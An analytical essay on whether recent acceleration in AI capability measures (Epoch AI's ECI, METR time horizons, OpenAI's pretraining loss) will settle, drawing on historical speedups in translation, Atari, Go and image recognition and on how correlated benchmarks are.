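Before neural networks, the best translation programs were statistical and combined short phrases from existing translations. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the wording matches a human translation. On one English–German test, the University of Edinburgh's best statistical system improved from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015. Its neural system scored 24.7 in 2016, a one-year gain that would have taken about three years at the earlier rate.

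Google's switch to neural translation came the same year. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people to rate translations of single sentences from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, Google's old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators. From Chinese to English, the three scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64, and it closed 60%. These ratings compare systems at one moment, so they measure the size of the gain but not the rate of progress before or after it.

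Another English–German test, from 2014, provides the most useful record of the later rate. Google's 2016 system scored 24.6 on it. The Transformer, a new network design, reached 28.4 in 2017, and in 2018 researchers at Facebook and Google reached 35.0 by adding a very large amount of machine-translated text. The best score then barely changed for three years. Progress had accelerated for two years before it stalled, and a forecaster in 2018 could easily have mistaken this speedup for compounding acceleration.

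Progress on BLEU, an automatic score for translation, had stalled, but it's unclear whether translation had reached a ceiling. A good translation can differ from the reference, so nobody knows what score a perfect one should get. Microsoft claimed human parity on Chinese–English news in 2018, but Läubli, Sennrich and Volk soon found that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they could see whole documents.

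### Atari and Go

DQN, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues tested it on 49 games. It beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them and got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The Atari test was only a few years old, so there is hardly any earlier trend for comparison.

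Atari is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that speedups settle quickly. On a larger set of 57 games, DQN's median score was 79% of the human tester's. Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, reached 223% in 2017, so the score took almost three years to triple. About a year later, R2D2 reached roughly 1,900%, more than eight times Rainbow's score, though it also played far more games in training. MuZero, the next leading system, reached only about 2,040% in 2019.

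The significance of these later gains is doubtful. In some Atari games a competent player can keep collecting points almost indefinitely, so a median of 19 times the human score doesn't mean that a program is 19 times as good as the human. A more meaningful goal was to beat the human tester at every game. DeepMind's Agent57 did this in 2020, which completed that version of the test.

Computer Go has a longer history. Go programs usually played strong professionals with handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. MoGo beat a professional with nine stones in August 2008, and Zen won with four in March 2012. Dolbaram also won with four in March 2015. A year later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap. Programs had gained five stones in six and a half years, then gained four in one year, which would have taken about five years at the earlier average rate. This is a rough estimate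 because the professionals varied in strength.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports DeepMind's own ratings of four versions of AlphaGo. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain per year since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the European champion Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
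| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | about 1,400 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | about 1,300 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | about 400 |

Go ratings kept rising at the same pace for more than a year, and then the pace fell by about two-thirds. Two Go programs can always play each other, so Go has no test that stops measuring progress as Switchboard did, and nobody knows how far these ratings are from perfect play. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, and the series ends largely because the company moved on to other problems. The series therefore can't show what rate of improvement Go programs would have settled at if the same effort had continued.

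### Jumps in AI and in other technologies

These gains seemed enormous at the time, and one way to check that impression is to convert them into years of past progress. AI Impacts did this in its survey of past technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, uses the word "discontinuity" for abrupt progress far above the previous trend. The calculation is:

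discontinuity in years = (gain since the last record ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. According to its methodology page (AI Impacts, 2019), a researcher also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful. If it was, the discontinuity is "robust".

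AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of the previous trend, depending on the scale, which is short of the ten-year threshold. The same figures can be calculated from the contest results, which also show how good AlexNet would have had to be to pass that threshold.

| Scale | Years of past progress in 2012 | Discontinuity | Error rate needed for ten years |
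|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3.9 | 2.9 years | Impossible |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 5.1 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6.7 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

Even a perfect program would have missed the ten-year threshold on the plain error rate. Errors had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so going from 25.8% to zero would have been 10.75 years of progress, a discontinuity of 9.75 years. AI Impacts considers the other two scales more plausible, because it should be easier to go from 50% errors to 49% than to halve an error rate of 2%. The earlier trend is also based on a single year's change. So AlexNet's failure to reach ten years is weak evidence that it was an ordinary advance.

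A test for sudden jumps also misses most of what happened in image recognition. Between 2011 and 2015, the winning error rate fell from 25.8% to 3.57%, which on the logarithmic scale equals about 22 years of progress at the old rate. AlexNet accounts for only about five of those years, and the rest came from the sustained pace afterwards.

The wider survey covers 37 or 38 trends (AI Impacts gives both counts). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts looked for technologies that were likely to have jumped, so the survey can only suggest an upper limit on how common such events are. Neither of its two AI trends, ImageNet and the strength of chess programs, had a discontinuity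 of even ten years.

Progress after the jumps is more relevant to the argument from precedent. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that someone who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material put it 140 years ahead of trend, and the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. The brightness of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. If the recent AI speedup follows the same pattern, progress will continue at a much faster rate than before the speedup.

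The survey also includes a case that resembles compounding acceleration. The size of British warships followed a curve that bent upward ever more steeply and, if extended, reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steepening curve. The curve fitted the data well until shortly before growth stopped. By many measures, it then took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

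### How well the claim of settling holds

| Record | Fast period | What followed | Had the test run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labelling | 2012–2015 | Slower in percentage points, but still faster than before 2012 in proportional terms | Partly |
| Switchboard | 2011–2017 | About the rate of the early 2000s | Largely |
| English–German translation | 2016–2018 | Almost no gain in the automatic score | Unclear |
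| Atari | 2015–2018 | Slight further gains | Yes, once a program beat the human tester at every game |
| Go | 2015–2017 | Slower gains, then the developer stopped | No |

The claim that progress settled fits all five records if "settled" means only that the rate of progress stopped rising. None kept accelerating for more than a few years, although translation and Atari sped up again after their first burst. The claim is much weaker if it means that progress returned to its old rate. Switchboard is the only good example of that, and its later rate is the one most distorted by test flaws.

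The test alone does not clearly explain any of the slowdowns. Switchboard comes closest, but progress on CallHome slowed too. ImageNet labelling was near its ceiling by 2016, but detection also slowed while it still had plenty of room to improve. Atari is harder to judge because the scores that kept rising no longer meant much. The early speedups therefore probably did settle, though nobody can measure the new rate with any confidence for at least three of the five.

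The five records are also far from independent. Microsoft's 2016 speech recogniser included versions of VGG and ResNet, two networks designed for the ImageNet contests of 2014 and 2015, so part of the speedup in speech came from the speedup in images. DeepMind produced the Go record and much of the Atari one, and AlphaGo Zero also used a ResNet-type network. On a strict count, the five records are one or two cases, for which the earlier illustrative calculation gives a 67% to 75% probability of settling.

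The earlier speedups are also a poor guide to timing. They lasted from about two years in Go to about six in speech recognition. If the recent speedup began in September 2024 and lasts between two and six years, it would end sometime between late 2026 and 2030.

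## What measurements of general models show since 2022

By the summer of 2026, general models were improving about twice as fast as before 2024, but the rate of improvement had stopped rising. Two measurements from November 2026 cast some doubt on whether the rate is still steady. A new model scored well above the trend on the ECI, and OpenAI's pretraining loss, according to figures it published, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Either could be an early sign of compounding acceleration, though each also has a more ordinary explanation.

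### Putting old and new models on one scale

Hardly any benchmark gives useful information about both a 2022 model and a 2026 one, so a trend across those years depends on how the ECI links different tests. Its formula has the same form as one in item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who took different tests. Epoch AI also applies this theory to individual questions in a separate index of mathematical ability.

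Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, both with a slope α of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the test it took. A third model, released between them, scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. Because σ(2.2) is 0.9, these scores put it 2.2 units above the old model and 2.2 units below the new one. The new model is therefore 4.4 units better than the old one, although they have no test in common. By the same formula, the new model would score about 99% on the easy test, so we would learn little by giving it that test.

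A gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success on any given question by a fixed factor (about 2.7 with a slope of 1), wherever on the scale the gain occurs. A straight line on the ECI therefore roughly means that the odds of success on a fixed test grow by the same proportion every year. It doesn't imply that each year's progress is equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

The scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and re-estimates the whole index, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. In Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In its data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1.

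### A jump and then a straight line

Epoch AI first detected the speedup by fitting two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the 17 record ECI scores set between December 2021 and December 2025. The best of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The two lines fitted better than a single straight line, but with only 17 records the size of the speedup was uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

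The interval for the bend ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This oddly early date may result from the method, which requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, joined lines can only fit the jump by starting the steeper slope too early. Epoch AI's later fit, which allows a gap between the lines, shows how large this effect can be. Its two lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the steeper one, extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024.

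The joined lines were also compared with only one alternative, a single straight line. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves was a harder test because it ranked them by how well they forecast. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. For the ECI, the analysts first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. They also repeated the comparison with daily values of the best score, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

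Two separate lines fit the data best on three of the four measures, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. There is a jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as the other. There was no speedup on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML.

This is good evidence for a lasting rise in the rate of progress, but weaker evidence that the rate has stopped rising. Epoch AI chose to divide the models into reasoning and non-reasoning after seeing how much had changed, and nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have used that division. Six months is also a short time in which to detect a rising rate. If progress starts at 14 points a year and the rate stays constant, the gain over six months is 7.0 points. If the rate grows by 30% a year, the gain is 7.5 points, and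 ordinary differences between models would easily hide the extra half point. After three years, the gain would be 42 points at the constant rate and 64 at the growing rate.

Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models comes from the larger set of data available by September 2026, and the 13 record scores behind it still follow a straight line. A cruder check also shows a steady rate. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the acceleration had been compounding, the second rate would have been clearly higher.

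In the speedup formula, the old yearly gain b was about 6 points, the jump d was 4.7 points and the extra yearly gain c was about 8 points. The jump equaled roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the extra yearly gain had added almost three times as many points as the jump.

The old rate of 6 points a year is the least reliable of these numbers. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and by April 2024 the best score, from GPT-4 Turbo, was only 1.4 points higher. Over the next eleven months, the best non-reasoning models gained 10 points, a rate of about 11 a year. The rate of 6 averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, so this pattern could partly be noise. But it suggests that progress may have sped up some months before the first reasoning models, and that reasoning explains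 less of the change than the two separate lines imply. With the longer history that Epoch AI used in its first analysis, the old rate was 8.3 points a year and the speedup was less than twofold.

Whatever the exact ratio, general models had so far followed the precedent of 2012–2016. Their progress sped up and then continued steadily at the higher rate, as it had in image recognition. The ImageNet winners can be compared on a scale like the one underlying the ECI by taking the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, they gained 0.12 units in 2011, an average of 0.56 units a year from 2012 to 2015, and 0.24 units a year in 2016 and 2017. Image recognition therefore kept up its faster pace for four years before slowing by more than half. By June 2026, the straight-line trend for reasoning models had lasted less than two years, and its straightness doesn't indicate how much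 longer it will continue.

### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that the model had scored 174 on the ECI, beating the previous record of 169. Epoch AI's straight line, extended to the release date, gives 167.9, so the model scored about 6 points above it. The line would not reach 174 until April 2027.

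Epoch AI also calculates a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. On that day it ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so 174 was right at its upper edge. If the old trend still held, a score that high would have had about a one-in-twenty chance. The chance is somewhat higher in practice, because several companies release models and people notice whichever one does best. But Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, which makes a lucky score for a single model a less likely explanation.

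The record also followed a quiet stretch, in which no model released between June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. By the start of September, the best score was almost 3 points below the trend line, which had risen to 165. The rate of improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is 27 points a year, nearly double the trend, but that calculation runs from a low point to a high one. Adding the new record to Epoch AI's 13 and refitting the line raises its slope only from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year.

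Three futures are consistent with this record. One model may have happened to score unusually high, in which case later models will return to the trend line. Scores may instead have jumped to a higher level, from which they will rise by 14 points a year and reach about 188 in November 2027. Or the yearly gain may have risen again. If it has doubled, the best score will be above 200 by then.

Observers disagree about which of these is most likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models available in early November could fit a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's models are getting the speedup that OpenAI's got in 2024,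 only later. If so, the best score overall could rise quickly for a while without any new acceleration in the underlying technology.

### Longer tasks and wider margins of error

METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026, METR published a revised set of tasks that added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated from the revised figures that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

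Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, so the growth rate was about the same in both estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon has followed a straight line with about twice its old slope, much like the ECI. The agreement between the estimates is imperfect evidence of a constant rate, because METR changed its tasks again between them. A change in the last few months also might not show up in a two-year average.

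The change of tasks also affects how large the speedup appears. With METR's older tasks, Epoch AI had found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Some of the difference between five months and 3.6 may come from better measurement, and some from the faster models of 2026.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The table gives METR's figures on the older tasks, as Epoch AI lists them.

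| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 31 min | 46 min to 2 h 43 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 7 min to 4 h 31 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |

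The elevenfold range for Claude Opus 4.5 is about three and a half doublings, or a year of progress at the recent pace, so this estimate alone can't show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. The bottom of the range is below the central estimate for GPT-5. The range is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

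METR has since built harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months means the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months, which is close to METR's own estimate, although the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

How long the tasks take people is also uncertain, but METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation and tested other choices, such as counting failed human attempts. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But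 the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for an error that grows with the length of the task, which would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so METR would have underestimated both the length of those tasks and the horizons of recent models. The true growth would then be faster than METR's estimate.

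Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks supports the same conclusion. In that analysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes of human working time, then rises steadily. The leading models passed through much of this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so part of the growth in their time horizons took little improvement in ability. Reasoning models have since doubled their horizons faster on the harder part of the scale, so progress has probably sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

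### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code grew, in relative terms, by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

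If the new slope lasts, it would be a much larger speedup than any measured with the ECI or the time horizon. It would also be harder to dismiss as an effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI measured the loss before that stage of training.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that it had not yet been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation, which any alternative has to improve on.

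The older models in the series support this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss. OpenAI had therefore reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss fourteen months earlier with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, but its next models had worse losses. The nearly flat line up to 2026 reflects what OpenAI chose to release or managed to scale, and the underlying research may have progressed faster.

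The loss fell at 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at 0.156 a year for the next nine months. The total fall since 2022 was about 0.2, an average of about 0.045 a year. If gw is right that OpenAI is catching up on a backlog, that average is roughly the normal pace, and the steep fall will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The break would then be a jump spread over many months, after which the loss would fall at less than a third of its recent rate.

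The fall has continued so far. Mowshowitz notes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next, unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. That is some evidence against a small backlog, but not against a large one. Because the 13 models cover more than four years, only a few determine the slope after the break.

The measurement may also make the break look larger than it is. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, which Mowshowitz considers possible, the loss probably improved more before 2026 than the series shows, which would make the true ratio of the slopes less than seven. The philosopher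 Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December 2026 in response to OpenAI's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss of Anthropic's models also falls over time, but the two companies' figures are not directly comparable because loss depends on how a company divides its text and which text it uses for the test.

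### Why the index scores did not break at the same time

Even if OpenAI's models improved seven times faster from February 2026, their scores on other measures did not speed up, at least at first. Between 5 February and 13 August 2026, the best ECI score rose from 156.2 to 162.5, a rate of 12 points a year, which is slightly below the trend.

On 5 December 2026, METR's researchers suggested a possible reason why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. They propose that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the extra text a model writes while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its regular research.

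The reasoning is plausible. An index score measures a finished model that can reason at length before it answers, so it depends on both what the model learned in pretraining and how much the extra reasoning adds. For example, if one model gains 20 points from reasoning at length, and its successor starts 10 points higher because of better pretraining but gains only 15 from reasoning, the final score rises by only 5 points.

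Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, but their ECI scores were 21 points apart. So OpenAI's scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while the loss barely moved. In the first half of 2026, the loss fell quickly while scores rose at their usual rate.

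These observations suggest that the straight line on the ECI may combine two sources of progress. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied most of the gains at first. If better pretraining supplied more of the gains in 2026 and the overall pace stayed the same, those two must have supplied less. No one has measured the contributions separately across the whole period, so this remains a conjecture. Better pretraining could also take time to raise scores, because developers need to learn how to train a new base model well. In that case, the record of November 2026 might be the missing break in the line, delayed by several months.

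### A forecast of slowing, and how it has fared

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? A Competing Hypothesis*, a paper from February 2026, models capability as the product of the base model's quality and the contribution of reasoning. It predicts that growth will slow unless there are new breakthroughs.

Gains from base models and from reasoning multiply, as an example with time horizons shows. Suppose, for illustration, that improvements in base models double the horizon every seven months, and that reasoning then introduces a second factor that also doubles every seven months. Their product quadruples every seven months, so the horizon doubles every three and a half. On a logarithmic scale, the line suddenly becomes twice as steep, although neither factor is accelerating. Once reasoning stops improving, the doubling time returns to seven months. If base models also stop improving,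 the horizon stops growing.

*METR Time Horizons* made a similar forecast for a more specific reason. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation, because a company can raise that share from small to sizable only once.

Neither forecast had come true by November 2026. The time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, and the best ECI score was above its line. The simplest version of the two-part model also fits OpenAI's loss figures poorly. By that measure, OpenAI's base models barely improved between 2023 and 2025, so they can't have accounted for half of the growth in capability.

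The evidence better supports the more general claim that progress continues only while new sources of improvement replace fading ones. OpenAI improved its pretraining in early 2026, about when the gains from expanding reinforcement learning might have begun to shrink. Machine translation followed a similar course from 2016 to 2018, with one improvement after another until scores stalled.

A forecast of slowing "without new breakthroughs" is hard to test. If OpenAI's return to pretraining counts as a breakthrough, the condition did not hold, so the forecast has not failed. If it was just delayed scaling, as gw argues, there was no breakthrough, and growth should have slowed by now or be about to. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. In that case too, the forecast's condition would not hold.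 The forecast in the post on time horizons is easier to test because it gives specific years. It will have been wrong if horizons are still doubling every three or four months at the end of 2027.

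## Gains across many benchmarks at once

AlexNet could only label photographs, while a better general model now raises scores in mathematics, programming, science and many other subjects. This breadth is a better argument for a long steady trend than for continued acceleration. People tend to conclude from it that the recent speedup must be real, because scores are rising on so many tests, and that it will last, because a model that does many things won't soon run out of things to get better at. But the scores rise together partly because the tests measure much the same thing, and a real speedup can still end, as the one in image recognition did.

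### How much forty benchmarks count for

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, pair by pair, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were almost as closely correlated (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

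Principal component analysis summarizes such a table of correlations by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied it to the scores of 77 openly available models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer who used the same recipe with more compute got a model that did better on nearly all the tests.

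Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated this analysis on newer benchmarks, and the first component explained about half of the variation. This doesn't show the general factor has weakened since 2024. Epoch AI used different tests and had to fill in many missing scores, while Ruan and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, which tends to raise correlations between benchmarks.

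Epoch AI's second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on it if they did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and lower if they did well on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

How much independent evidence do such closely related tests provide? Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of the result by n. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of ρ, the variance falls by a smaller factor, which is the effective number of measurements:

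effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Forty benchmarks with a pairwise correlation of 0.7 would count as about 1.4 independent ones, or 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.7).

| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

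Adding tests soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent tests can never exceed 1/ρ. When all pairs of tests are equally correlated, the effective number is 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variation. A share of 80% corresponds to 1.25 independent tests, and a share of 50% corresponds to 2.

The other 38 or so benchmarks are still useful, because any single test may contain bad questions or happen to suit one company's model, and averaging over forty removes most of that effect. But averaging can't remove anything that moves all the scores together. If a company has an unusually good year and releases a model that is better at everything, all forty scores rise because of one event.

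ρ must be chosen with care. Scores on two benchmarks can be correlated simply because both rise over time, which is little evidence that they sped up together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The remaining variation still had an average correlation of 0.71, which makes the five benchmarks equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Even 0.71 may be too high here. When weak and strong models are released at about the same time, the weak ones score below the trend on every test and the strong ones above it, which raises the correlation without showing anything about the pace of the best models. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between changes of pace on different benchmarks. If it were 0.3, forty benchmarks would count as about three independent ones.

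The same caution applies to the agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon, which both show the rate of progress roughly doubling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, so the two measures are closer to one piece of evidence than to two independent ones.

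### Which kinds of work have sped up

Scores on different benchmarks can be highly correlated over time even if progress has sped up on only some of them. Suppose one score rises 10 points in each of two years and then 20 in each of the next two, while another rises 10 points every year. The correlation between the two scores is 0.98.

WeirdML may be a real example. It has about the same weight in Epoch AI's general component as the FrontierMath problems, so models that are good in general tend to be good at it, yet it showed no speedup. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions could be responsible. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working that way. A computer scores WeirdML's programming tasks, so easy checking is apparently not enough to produce a speedup, and developers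 may also have to train for the particular conditions. Alternatively, WeirdML may have sped up without the data showing it, because they cover only about a year before the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which it found a speedup lean heavily on programming and mathematics, partly because those subjects are convenient to test. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein says METR also concentrates on software because skill at software and AI research bears directly on the dangers METR studies, AI developers work hard on it, and a program can check the results. Writing a program to judge whether a short story is good is much harder. Rein accepts that measuring what developers focus on may overestimate AI's abilities elsewhere.

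Automatic checking also helps reinforcement learning, so progress is most likely to have sped up on the tasks that are easiest to test. An index built from available benchmarks therefore probably overstates the speedup in useful work as a whole.

There is better evidence that progress itself is broad. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's 2025 comparison found broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains. The time horizons themselves were very different, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Domains that grow at the same rate, though, stay a fixed time apart. If horizons double every four months, a domain whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is a little over two years behind. But METR made this comparison when reasoning models were still new, and similar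 growth across nine domains doesn't mean that growth had sped up in all of them.

People have to judge the results of much other work, and the evidence there is patchier. One fairly broad test is GDPval, in which professionals grade the products of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Margondai and colleagues report that performance roughly tripled between OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models. That is rapid progress, although there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

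METR added tasks that require more judgement to its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead the ECI. This is a useful caution against reading too much into ECI scores, but it provides little evidence about the rate of progress. A pass mark can hide fast progress until models reach it, because a model that improves from hopeless to nearly acceptable still fails.

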